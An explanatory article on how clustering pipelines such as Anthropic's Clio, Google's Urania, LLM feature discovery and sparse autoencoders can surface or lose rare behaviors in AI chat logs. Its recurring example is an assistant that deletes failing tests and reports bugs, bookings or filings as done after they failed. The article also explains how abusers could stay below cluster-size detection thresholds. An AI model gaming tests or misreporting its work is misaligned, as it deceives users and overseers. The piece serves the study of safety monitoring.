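The analyst chooses the number of categories at the top and the number of levels, $L$. Clio then shrinks the list by the same factor at every level:

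$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here $n_l$ is the target number of clusters at level $l$. For 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is $(10/1000)^{1/2} = 0.1$, so the levels have 1,000, 100 and 10 clusters. Tamkin and colleagues use these sizes in their cost estimate for 100,000 conversations.

| Merge | Neighborhoods | Names proposed in each | Target | Range the prompts allow |
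|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100 | 25 | about 4 | 100 | 50–150 |
| 100 to 10 | 2 or 3 | 3 to 5 | 10 | 5–15 |

The third column assumes that Clio divides the target evenly among neighborhoods, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper's text gives the permitted range as $n_l \pm 1.5\,n_l$, which would allow a negative number of clusters, so the table uses the range in Clio's prompts, which is half to one and a half times the target.

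With four levels, the factor is about 0.22 and the levels have 1,000, 215, 46 and 10 clusters. Each parent then has fewer than five children on average instead of ten, so each child has more influence on its parent's name. However, the analyst has one more level to click through.

Merging clusters into a hierarchy is the cheapest part of a Clio run. A run on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81, of which $45 is for the summaries, $3.75 for naming the base clusters and $0.06 for the hierarchy. An analyst could repeat the merge twenty times for about $1.20 to see which categories recur, but changing the facet question means paying for new summaries.

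### Where a distinct cluster loses its name

Suppose an analyst asks how the assistant approached each task, and k-means groups the false repairs into their own cluster. Claude names it "Removed failing tests and reported a fix". That name can still disappear in several ways as clusters are merged into higher levels of the hierarchy.

The cluster of false repairs is grouped with about 39 others, mostly about ordinary programming work, and Claude has to cover all of them with about four names. The prompt tells Claude to write a specific name where many clusters share a theme, but only one cluster has this theme. Claude might still propose "Misreported the results of coding work". Claude then merges the most similar proposals until about 100 names are left, and this one may be lost. If it is, Claude must still assign the cluster to one of the remaining names, because the assignment prompt has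 no "none of these" option. The false repairs go to the best match, perhaps with nine clusters of honest repairs. Finally, Claude renames that parent to describe all ten children, which a name like "Repaired and tested code" would do.

Unlike a group that k-means never separated, a cluster merged into a broader category still exists under its own name at the bottom of the hierarchy. An analyst who opens every branch will find it, but one who reads only the 10 top-level names and the 100 below them won't. The hierarchy was meant to save people from reading all 1,000 base names.

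As a partial safeguard, Anthropic asks for specific names in its merging prompts, with a slight preference for those that clearly describe harmful behavior. That preference might help a cluster about false reports, but it doesn't help one about something odd and harmless, such as an assistant that keeps slipping into rhyme.

In published examples, category names get vaguer at higher levels of the hierarchy. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with OpenAI's models. One user wanted to reduce the load on a graphics chip while training a language model. Clio put the request under "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation", then under "Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models", and finally under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Another user wanted examples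 of things that are real to our knowledge but not real in themselves, such as money. Clio put that chat in philosophy categories at the two lower levels, and in the same top-level category as the graphics chip request.

Tamkin and colleagues also tried building the hierarchy with HDBSCAN and agglomerative clustering, a family that includes Ward's method. They judged the results worse than Claude's but gave no figures.

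### Why the number of clusters is secret

Clio sets $k$ based on sample size, and $k$ can reach many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic withholds the values because they could reveal how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed without forming a distinct cluster.

By the separation condition from the worked example, with $d^2 = 0.05$, a campaign needs about 35 chats in the sample to get its own cluster if clusters average 100 chats, and about 340 if they average 1,000. Someone running a network of fake accounts could keep its volume just below this limit if they knew $k$ and roughly what share of traffic Anthropic samples.

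The cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, but Tamkin and colleagues present it as a rough calculation and don't tie it to the settings of a real run. Without knowing the chosen $k$, outsiders can't tell whether a behavior missing from Clio's published categories was too rare to get its own cluster or was absent from the data. Tamkin and colleagues caution that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

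### Minimum sizes, and runs without them

In research runs, Clio also discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts. Anthropic keeps the minimums private as well. The rule protects users, since a cluster built from one person's chats might describe that person's illness or lawsuit. Finally, Claude rates the name and description of every remaining cluster on a five-point privacy scale, and Clio removes the clusters that reveal too much.

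A behavior can therefore meet the condition for its own center and still be missing from the results. The account minimum also favors behaviors that are spread across many users. Fifty false repairs from fifty users are more likely to stay in than fifty that one user provoked with an unusual setup, although developers might learn just as much about the model from the second case.

Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the privacy check when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, a help page for users, describes this as a different version of Clio, whose results a small number of authorized staff can link back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report three catches:

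- Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the public announcement, dates the discovery of this network to late September. No single conversation broke the rules.
- Many accounts were using an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play.
- Several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

The first two cases formed large clusters, and the third stood out because of its traffic. These cases are good evidence that Clio finds coordinated abuse at high volume, but we can learn little from them about what it finds at low volume, even with the minimums off.

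Two other safety uses started from filtered data. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Claude 3 Haiku flagged conversations that related, "even if only loosely", to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered only those it flagged. Staff then read the clusters. Most were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Some led to further Clio runs, limited manual review and the removal of accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy prohibits. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, it used the same process on conversations in which Claude was operating one.

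If a hypothetical 2% of all conversations touched on US politics, every kind of election misuse would be 50 times as common in the filtered sample as in the full one.

Analysts can also look for concerning clusters without relying on their names. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, Anthropic compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of conversations in it that Anthropic's existing safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements revealed classifier errors. The classifiers often missed translations of explicit text, and they flagged harmless résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

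A cluster's average score helps identify a rare behavior only if that behavior makes up a good part of the cluster. Adding 50 conversations that score 5 to 2,000 that score 1 raises the average to only 1.1. Anthropic's published chart omits clusters that average below 1.75 to keep it legible. If every conversation in a cluster scores either 1 or 5, nearly a fifth must score 5 for the average to reach 1.75.

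### How well Clio recovers known categories

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on chats whose topics they knew. They wrote down 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a version of Claude without the usual refusals invent narrower topics and user messages for each one. Claude then continued the conversations as if replying to real users, which produced 19,476 chats in 15 languages. Clio summarized the chats and formed base clusters without any hints. For the next level, the researchers gave Claude the 20 true category names and had it assign each base cluster to one.

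Clio put 94% of the chats into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to write or describe such material and partly to overlap between the categories.

The 94% accuracy is a fair measure of how well Clio sorts chats into large, known topics, but it provides very little evidence about rare groups. The categories averaged nearly 1,000 chats each. With 100 chats to a cluster, each category could have filled about ten clusters, so none was likely to be absorbed into another. And because the researchers supplied the top-level names, the test could not show whether Clio would have found those categories on its own. If the researchers had included ten chats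 showing an unexpected behavior and Clio had misplaced all ten, accuracy would have fallen by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without supplying the names and compared the results by eye. Most of the groups were reasonable. For example, questions about software development mostly went into a category for software help. But a large part of the questions about geopolitics went into "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". They call this technically correct, though the category covers more than one kind of request. Its name doesn't mention geopolitics, even though that was one of only 20 subjects in the data.

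Manual checks also gave high figures. Reviewers looked at 5,904 assignments in 183 base clusters, and about half of the clusters were built from conversations that safety systems had flagged. The cluster titles were accurate 99% of the time for ordinary conversations and 96% for flagged ones. Most of the inaccurate titles for flagged conversations named the type of harm too generically, so some detail is lost before merging starts.

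On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. That error is small for a study of common topics, but the 50 false repairs made up only 2.4% of their cluster. All the examples of a rare behavior can therefore make up a smaller share of a cluster than the share of misfits reviewers would consider normal.

Reviewers also compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and found 96% of them accurate. The typical mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation with several topics.

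Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio only identifies patterns across many conversations and is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse. They consider this limit inherent in Clio's design. They also expect its embedding model and k-means to group rare topics poorly, but think better components might fix this.

### Google's version with a mathematical privacy guarantee

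Clio's privacy depends on Claude following instructions, and on minimum sizes that nobody outside Anthropic knows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a paper from Google, set out to produce similar categories with a guarantee that doesn't depend on how a language model behaves. Their tool is differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what comes out. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two collections $x$ and $x'$ that differ by one conversation, and for any set of results $E$,

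$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding or removing one conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$, called the privacy budget, gives stronger privacy but requires more random noise.

The guarantee covers single conversations. For a group of ten, the factor grows to $e^{10\varepsilon}$, so differential privacy doesn't in principle rule out a category for ten false repairs. How much detail is lost in practice depends on where the noise is added.

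Urania begins much like Clio. Google's Gemini summarizes each conversation in at most 20 words, and all-mpnet-base-v2 embeds the summary. A noisy version of k-means then finds cluster centers, and Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest one. Urania also adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, Gemini takes a sample of conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and Gemini writes the cluster's label from the most frequent keywords, without access to any conversation.

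The fixed list can also hide a behavior. If it contains "debugging" and "testing" but nothing about false reports, a cluster made up entirely of false repairs would get a label about debugging and testing.

Anthropic hadn't published Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues wrote a simplified version for comparison, Simple-CLIO. It uses ordinary k-means with about 150 conversations per cluster, and labels each cluster from sample summaries inside and just outside it. They ran both programs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, and measured topic coverage, the share of topics in Simple-CLIO's labels that also turned up in Urania's. They spent separate budgets on clustering and on keywords:

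| Budget for clustering | Budget for keywords | Clusters, about | Topic coverage | Judge preferred Urania's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | unlimited | not given | 0.907 | not given |
| 10 | 5 | 3,700 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 3,300 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | not given | 0.271 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 300 | 0.078 | 64% |

Lowering the clustering budget from 10 to 8 removed 11% of the clusters and 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the clustering step, which produces fewer usable centers on a smaller budget and places some centers so far from any data that no conversation joins them. They suspect that the noisy clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but their evaluation can't show which kinds.

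Small groups may be what went missing, since a slightly misplaced center matters less to a group of 5,000 than to one of 50, but this is a guess. The measure also has problems. Liu and colleagues extracted the topics with BERTopic, which itself clusters texts, and 300 labels give it much less to work with than 3,700. This may explain part of the last drop.

Liu and colleagues showed a language model a conversation together with both labels and asked which label described it better. Surprisingly, the model chose Urania's label 62–70% of the time across all the settings they tried (last column). They suggest that a label built from a few frequent keywords can be more concise and focused.

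Liu and colleagues' own examples suggest the opposite. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-CLIO's label was "Russian Language Support and Communication" and Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues think people might notice the loss of detail, whereas a language model favors breadth. When the judge scored labels separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both programs averaged below 1.4, so it was choosing between labels that it rated as poor.

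The judge also could not detect lost categories, because it saw one conversation at a time. At the tightest budget, Urania covered 8% of the topics and still won 64% of the comparisons. A developer who tuned a pipeline by this score alone could lose nearly all the small categories without noticing.

Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Google's summary for a wider audience, describe the same trade-off as a loss of granularity. *CALLIOPE* (2026) is more critical, calling Urania's grouping under a tight privacy budget somewhat random. It proposes dropping embeddings and having a language model invent the categories and sort texts into them, with noise added to the counts. As the budget approaches zero, the categories become what the model would guess without seeing any data. *CALLIOPE* reports better results than Urania even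 with looser budgets. Google has also used Urania on its own traffic, grouping requests to its image generator, Nano Banana, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

### From topics to conduct

Anthropic's published uses of Clio have moved away from the topics it was tested on. They were still close to those topics in 2025, when, as Liu and colleagues recount, researchers applied Clio to more than four million Claude.ai conversations to see which economic tasks people do with a chatbot's help. In 2026 Anthropic also used it to study Claude's reactions. According to *Clio*, an entry in an online index to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, the company clustered conversations by whether they drew negative, neutral or positive affect from existing models. It then used those clusters as starting points for simulated conversations in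 its assessment of Mythos Preview's welfare.

In August 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and reported on the first studies that outside researchers had designed with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions for about 250,000 conversations, such as where collaboration breaks down, how users feel, and how much time Claude saves programmers. The Stanford study, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), covers 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May. Its researchers first tried their questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations, because they could read those but were not allowed to read the Claude conversations.

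WildChat leans toward casual and creative use, and some questions that worked well in that rehearsal produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, according to Anthropic. Its own teams normally refine a question over several weeks.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), published with the results, explains how to read them. It notes that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to questions about topics. The 2024 paper did not validate questions about the model's behavior or the user's feelings, and Anthropic advises against citing the figures for clusters based on those questions. The 94% figure is therefore not evidence that a category like "Claimed success after a failed task" is accurate.

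Questions about behavior can also create clusters for problems that most of the conversations don't have. If a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one every time, however minor, and k-means will cluster the criticisms. Anthropic recommends offering an explicit "nothing notable" answer or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering. It also removed one question from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading descriptions.

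The preference for clearly harmful names might save a small cluster from a bland parent, but it can also make clusters look worse than they are. Anthropic found that cluster names sometimes reflect the worst interpretation of a behavior, such as "overconfidence" for a correct answer without caveats. Names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so the typical member can be milder than the label suggests. This is the reverse of absorption, because a few cases influence the name of a large group. A reader who treats the group's size as the frequency of the named behavior will overestimate that frequency, perhaps badly.

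According to the appendix, Anthropic drops clusters below the minimum size and merges some that are too small on their own, so a few published clusters combine unrelated activities. A behavior that k-means separated can therefore end up grouped with something else. Privacy testers at Imperial College London linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, which will probably cause more clusters to be dropped or merged.

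The three groups' results are public, except for the removed clusters, so anyone can count the clusters in these runs. Because some clusters were removed and others merged, the count is only a rough guide to $k$, and it doesn't show the settings of the safety runs.

Anthropic also states that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings. Small changes in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and a single cluster can combine several small topics. Differences in cluster size may be due to this randomness. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by having Claude sort conversations into fixed categories and count them, and using the open-ended clusters to see what each category contains.

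## Gemini transcripts: clustering described features instead of whole texts

Clio clusters the answers to one question per conversation, so every conversation ends up in exactly one base cluster. If an assistant repaired code, flattered the user and reported a success that never happened, at most one of these can decide where the conversation goes. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes a short exploratory project without this restriction. Its authors studied transcripts of Google's Gemini. They had a language model list the features of each transcript, meaning short descriptions of anything notable in it, such as "Uses emojis" or "Hallucinates tool call". Then they clustered the features instead of the transcripts:

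1. Split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's thoughts (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its responses.
2. Give a language model one piece at a time and have it list 10–20 features.
3. Embed every feature separately.
4. Cluster the user features, the thought features and the response features, each kind on its own.
5. Show a language model 100 random features from each cluster and ask for a label of around five words.

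The project covered 100,000 chat transcripts. The paper reports 20,000 features, but with 10–20 features of each of three kinds per transcript, there must have been three to six million, so 20,000 can only be the number of clusters. If that number covers all three kinds, a cluster has 150–300 features on average. If there were 20,000 clusters of each kind, the average is 50–100. The larger average seems more likely because the naming step draws 100 features per cluster. The paper names neither the embedding model nor the clustering algorithm.

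### Six outputs, grouped by topic and by behavior

Six invented outputs show what changes when one transcript can belong to several clusters.

| Output | What the assistant did | Features a model might list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaired a sorting function and ran the tests | Fixes code; Checks the result |
| 2 | Deleted a failing test and reported the bug as fixed | Fixes code; Claims success after a failure |
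| 3 | Booked a train and looked up the confirmation | Books travel; Checks the result |
| 4 | Reported a hotel as booked after the payment failed | Books travel; Claims success after a failure |
| 5 | Filed a tax form and confirmed its receipt | Helps with taxes; Checks the result |
| 6 | Reported a tax form as filed after the website rejected it | Helps with taxes; Claims success after a failure |

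Suppose first that a pipeline embeds each whole output as four numbers, one each for code, travel, taxes and false claims. Output 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0), output 2 is (1, 0, 0, 0.4), and the others follow the same pattern. The squared distance between two outputs is at most 0.16 if they share a topic and at least 2 if they don't, so k-means with three clusters returns the three topics.

Asking for two clusters doesn't separate the outputs by behavior either. Keeping one topic separate and merging the other two gives a sum of squared distances of 2.24. Dividing the outputs into honest and false reports gives 4, hardly better than the 4.24 from leaving all six in one cluster. The division by behavior would give the lower sum only if the fourth number rose from 0.4 to more than 1.15.

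If the pipeline embeds the twelve features instead, "Claims success after a failure" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so outputs 2, 4 and 6 share a cluster. Outputs 1, 3 and 5 share another, and each topic still has its own cluster. Every output belongs to two clusters, one for its topic and one for its behavior, so grouping by topic no longer prevents grouping by behavior.

The gain is larger for the 50 false claims scattered over 25 topics in the worked example. Even with a strong embedding, whole-text clustering needed about 131 clusters to separate them, and it split them into 25 pairs. If a model lists 15 features for each of the 10,050 outputs, the false claims yield 50 identical descriptions among about 150,700 others. By the same separation condition, with $d^2 = 0.5$ and the same spread, 79 common clusters are enough for k-means to give all 50 descriptions a single center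 of their own.

But this assumes that the model lists the false claim each time, which is unlikely because the Gemini project splits transcripts into pieces. A response that says only "The bug is fixed" can be recognized as false only from what the assistant did earlier. If the deleted test appears only in the thoughts, a model that reads the response alone can't tell that the claim is false. When it reads the thoughts, it might list "Removes a failing test" as a feature, but no feature would record the mismatch between the thoughts and the response.

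### How the feature prompt sets the granularity

The prompt contains 23 example features, including "Talks about apples", "Sycophantic response", "Typo" and "Displays evaluations awareness", and instructs the model not to anchor on them. It also gives three criteria: features should be interesting, different from one another, and at an "appropriate abstraction", meaning "neither so narrow as to apply to only a few examples" nor so broad that they distinguish nothing.

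This instruction affects which clusters appear, because a model could describe output 2 as "Deletes a failing sorting test", "Claims success after a failure" or "Is dishonest". With the narrowest wording, output 4 would become "Reports an unpaid hotel as booked" and output 6 "Reports a rejected tax form as filed", so the behavior would again be split by topic, even before clustering. With the broadest wording, false claims of success would share a cluster with flattery and invented citations.

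The model can't apply the criterion properly because it reads one piece at a time and has no information about how many other transcripts share a feature. The criterion also discourages the model from describing rare behaviors, since they appear in only a few transcripts. The prompt's request for interesting features, explained as "novel or surprising behaviors", has the opposite effect. It's hard to say which instruction has more influence, and the paper reports results for only one prompt.

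Features only have to differ from other features of the same piece. Across transcripts, models may call the same thing "Backtracks in reasoning" one time and "Self correction in reasoning" the next (both are on the list of examples), and with thousands of clusters, the two could easily end up in different ones.

Requiring 10–20 features has the same weakness as requiring a criticism of every conversation, because the model pads the list with features like the use of bullet points.

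Clustering is one way to reduce millions of proposed features to a readable list, and *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes another. A language model proposes yes-or-no features, such as whether a text implies a misunderstanding, and the pipeline keeps the subset that best helps a language model reconstruct the texts. A feature that describes a rare behavior helps reconstruct very few texts, so the pipeline would probably leave it out in favor of common features unless the builder asks for a long list.

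### What turned up in the Gemini transcripts

To sort the clusters, the authors had a language model rate them, ten at a time, from 1 to 100 by how interesting they would be to a safety researcher. They found many interesting ones, particularly among the thoughts. In some, Gemini was aware of how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it could still generate. In others, it considered whether a scenario was real or a roleplay, and in others it got stuck in infinite loops. Clusters with middling and low ratings also seemed to the authors to describe coherent behaviors.

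Of these clusters, the one about reality and roleplay is the weakest evidence that the method can find behaviors nobody asked about, because the prompt's examples already include "Very realistic", "Very fictional", "Roleplaying" and awareness of being evaluated. The clusters about token limits and loops are better evidence because they have no close counterpart among the examples.

The paper does not measure how well the labels fit the members of each cluster, so we don't know how accurate any of these clusters are. It also leaves out clusters that could leak user information or that described idiosyncratic parts of Gemini's thoughts, and some of the odder behaviors may have been in the second group.

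### Predicting a behavior from the request

The authors also tested whether the user's turns reveal when a behavior will occur. They took the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters and trained a simple statistical model, logistic regression, to predict each one from the list of user clusters present in the transcript. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged transcripts that really have the feature) and recall (the share of transcripts with the feature that the predictor flags):

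$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not the simple average the post describes, so it is closer to the lower of the two. Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of the transcripts, and a predictor catches 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. More than half of its flags are wrong, and its F1 is 0.57.

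The five best predictions of each kind were:

| Thought cluster | F1 | Response cluster | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age Estimation and Refinement Strategies | 0.78 | HTTP Status Codes and Errors | 0.89 |
| Exploration Mode Awareness and Logic | 0.70 | Portuguese Language and Variants | 0.85 |
| Detailed Pose Analysis and Description | 0.60 | Three Dimensional Coordinates | 0.84 |
| Game State Analysis and Evaluation | 0.59 | Boxed Final Answer Formatting | 0.80 |
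| Comparative Analysis and Evaluation | 0.53 | Korean Language and Script Features | 0.78 |

Every other thought cluster scored below 0.53, and the authors conclude that they mostly could not predict when a thought or response feature occurs. The successes are mostly obvious. For example, Portuguese in the request predicts Portuguese in the response, and math problems predict boxed answers. Nearly all of the ten are subjects or formats, and none is a behavior the authors singled out as interesting.

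The scores also depend on how consistently the language model lists features, so low scores for Gemini's other behaviors don't show that those behaviors have little to do with what users ask. If the language model mentions a behavior in only half of the transcripts where it occurs, a perfect predictor of the behavior has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of only 0.67. For the same reason, the size of a feature cluster is a poor measure of how often the behavior occurs.

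### Subject and manner in ordinary embeddings

This extra work is needed because embeddings of whole texts capture what a text is about more strongly than how it is written. Researchers on writing style ran into this problem earlier. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) trained embedding models to give texts by the same author similar embeddings. Authors tend to return to the same topics, so such a model can succeed by recognizing topics. To prevent this, the researchers contrasted each author's text with one by a different author from the same Reddit conversation, so that both were about roughly the same thing.

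They tested the result by giving the model an informal sentence and having it pick the closer of two others, an informal one about something else or a formal paraphrase of the first. The correct answer was the one in the same style. RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, chose it 5% of the time before this training, compared with 50% for random guessing. After the training, the best version chose it 42% of the time, so it still matched by content more often than by style.

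The gains from training an embedding to register manner varied widely around that average. Accuracy rose from 9% to 69% on formal against informal style, from 1% to 24% on complex against simple wording, and only from 0% to 4% on contractions ("don't" for "do not"). Wegmann and colleagues point out that the test is unusually hard because the wrong answer shares most of its words with the first sentence.

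They sorted 14,756 Reddit comments into seven clusters by style, and most of the patterns they could identify were typing habits. In one cluster, 97% of the comments had no final punctuation mark, compared with 37% on average in the others. In another, 90% used the curly apostrophe, which was almost absent from the other clusters. The clusters may also contain more complex patterns, since typing habits are the easiest to spot by eye. Still, removing the subject matter from an embedding doesn't guarantee that the clusters will reflect behavior.

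### Sparse autoencoders

Newer work gets at manner through the internal activity of a language model. While a model reads a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a much longer list $a$, from which it then rebuilds the original as well as it can:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

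Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$. The function $\sigma$ is simple and typically turns negative values into zero. A penalty keeps most entries of $a$ at zero for any given token. As a result, each entry, called a latent, tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method for general readers and explains how it can also be used to steer a model.

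Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such latents to represent whole texts. They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B read each text and ran an SAE from Goodfire on the activations. For each latent, they kept the highest value it reached on any token. This gives an embedding of 65,536 numbers, most of which have a label, such as "model is stuck in repetitive output loop". A language model can write such a label after comparing phrases that activate the latent with phrases that don't. The activations come from the model that reads the texts, so unlike clustering by the activations of the model under study, the method works on outputs of any model, including ones whose internals are secret.

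For clustering, Jiang and colleagues record only whether each latent is active in a text. The similarity of two texts is the number of latents active in both, divided by the number active in at least one (the Jaccard similarity). They then apply spectral clustering, which treats the texts as a network with links weighted by similarity and cuts that network where the links are weak.

On the full list of latents, a single behavior would still change the similarity very little. Suppose two replies activate 300 latents each and share 200, for a similarity of 200/400, or 0.50. If both also activate a latent for false claims of success, the similarity becomes 201/401, which still rounds to 0.50. The builder can change this by discarding latents. In what Jiang and colleagues call targeted clustering, they keep only the latents whose labels resemble a phrase such as "step by step reasoning".

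The researchers tried this on 1,000 written solutions to grade-school math problems, comparing it with ordinary OpenAI embeddings and with Instructor-large, an embedding model that accepts an instruction along with the text. They instructed Instructor-large to represent the solutions by their step-by-step reasoning style. To measure accuracy, they had a language model sort the solutions using only the cluster descriptions and counted how many it put back in their original cluster.

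| Representation | Clusters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | Time, distance and speed; money; counting objects | 0.42; 0.94; 0.98 |
| Instructed embeddings | Time; money; counting objects | 0.52; 0.98; 0.88 |
| SAE, 500 reasoning latents | "First" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct solutions | 0.75; 0.55; 0.73 |

Even with the instruction, the embeddings grouped the solutions by the subject of the problems. The SAE clusters group them by writing style, though two of the three subject clusters are more accurate than any SAE cluster. Jiang and colleagues also measured how tight each cluster is in the ordinary embeddings, compared with a random sample, using a z-score that is more negative for tighter clusters. The subject clusters scored between −15 and −46, and the SAE clusters between −2 and −4. Solutions written in the same style are scattered almost at random among the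 ordinary embeddings, so changing $k$ would probably never have revealed the SAE clusters.

A test with known answers supports this. Jiang and colleagues had a model generate 960 news paragraphs that varied independently in topic, sentiment, time frame (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). Targeted SAE clustering recovered each of the four more precisely than the two embedding models, which kept grouping the paragraphs by topic. However, the researchers specified which of the four they wanted each time, so the method is more useful for studying a suspected behavior than for finding behaviors nobody thought to test for.

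The SAE embedding has its own bias when it isn't given a target. On IMDb movie descriptions, ordinary embeddings grouped the films by genre, such as war or science fiction. The full SAE embedding grouped them by how the description begins: with "A" or "An", a number, the main character's name, the setting, or "The story of". These openings are a matter of manner, but a trivial one. When Jiang and colleagues asked for clusters by how the characters are described, the results were more meaningful but less reliable. The five clusters had an average accuracy of 0.40, and one scored 0.17, below the 0.20 expected from choosing among five at random. The instructed embeddings averaged 0.64, but they grouped the films by genre again.

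Ordinary embeddings sometimes capture behavior too. Jiang and colleagues made 50 clusters with each method on responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the accuracies were broadly similar. One cluster from the ordinary embeddings was "Assistant Expressing Confusion and Requesting Clarification", with an accuracy of 0.99. The behavior makes up most of the content of such a reply, so an embedding of the content captures it. False claims of success are harder to capture because the rest of the reply is a normal response about code.

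The difference between a text that discusses a behavior and one that exhibits it is clearest in search. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text that discussed such a malfunction, while the SAE returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et". A search of Gemini's transcripts with ordinary embeddings might likewise rank users' complaints about loops above transcripts in which Gemini is stuck in one.

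SAE embeddings also did well on rare material, though without clustering. Jiang and colleagues hid odd texts, such as Croatian passages full of emojis or baseball rules in slang, in a collection of 10,000. They then looked for pairs of latents that had dissimilar labels but occurred together far more often than chance. With 50 odd texts of one kind, the same ratio as the false repairs in the worked example, the odd combination appeared among the pairs. A language model that read the collection in ten batches of 1,000 detected it in only one to four batches, depending on the combination. But someone still has to go through the candidate pairs, and the researchers knew which ones they were looking for.

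SAEs cost less to run than the Gemini project's method, but they limit the analyst to a fixed set of features. A language model that lists features can describe anything and explain why a feature applies. With an SAE, a behavior can only appear if some latent responds to it, which depends on the SAE's training data. Goodfire trained this SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and it handled chat data better than other kinds of text. SAEs also suffer from feature absorption, in which a latent for something general can stay inactive where a more specific latent activates instead. Goodfire's interface also limited Jiang and colleagues to texts under 2,048 tokens, which excludes most long programming sessions.

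The vocabulary also has gaps that matter for safety. Of the 65,536 latents, 4,015 (about 6%) had no description. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire removed many features related to harm. Targeted clustering selects latents by their descriptions, so it could not select these.

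## Pass-fail records and activations as the basis for clusters

The embeddings discussed so far all represent text, including those from a sparse autoencoder. A pipeline can also cluster tasks by which models pass them, or answers by the model's activations as it writes them. Both kinds of data can separate outputs that read alike, but they also introduce new sources of error, such as a faulty grader that marks correct answers as failures.

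### Clustering tasks by which models fail

*FailureScope*, by Nicholas Saban, sorts test tasks rather than model outputs. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks (standard test sets) covering math, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Six of the 18 models answered all of the tasks, and results for the other twelve, which were older open models, came from a public leaderboard. Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed.

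Each of these tasks gets two vectors. One is an ordinary text embedding. The other is the pass-fail record, 18 numbers that show which models passed. The pipeline scales both to length 1 and joins them into one list, with a weight $\alpha$ that sets the mix:

$$z = [\,\alpha\, z_{\text{text}} \;\|\; (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{record}}\,].$$

With $\alpha = 1$ only the text counts, and with $\alpha = 0$ only the record. In between, the weight has a stronger effect than it seems to, because distances square it. If two tasks have texts at cosine distance $s$ and records at cosine distance $r$, their squared distance is

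$$2\alpha^2 s + 2(1-\alpha)^2 r.$$

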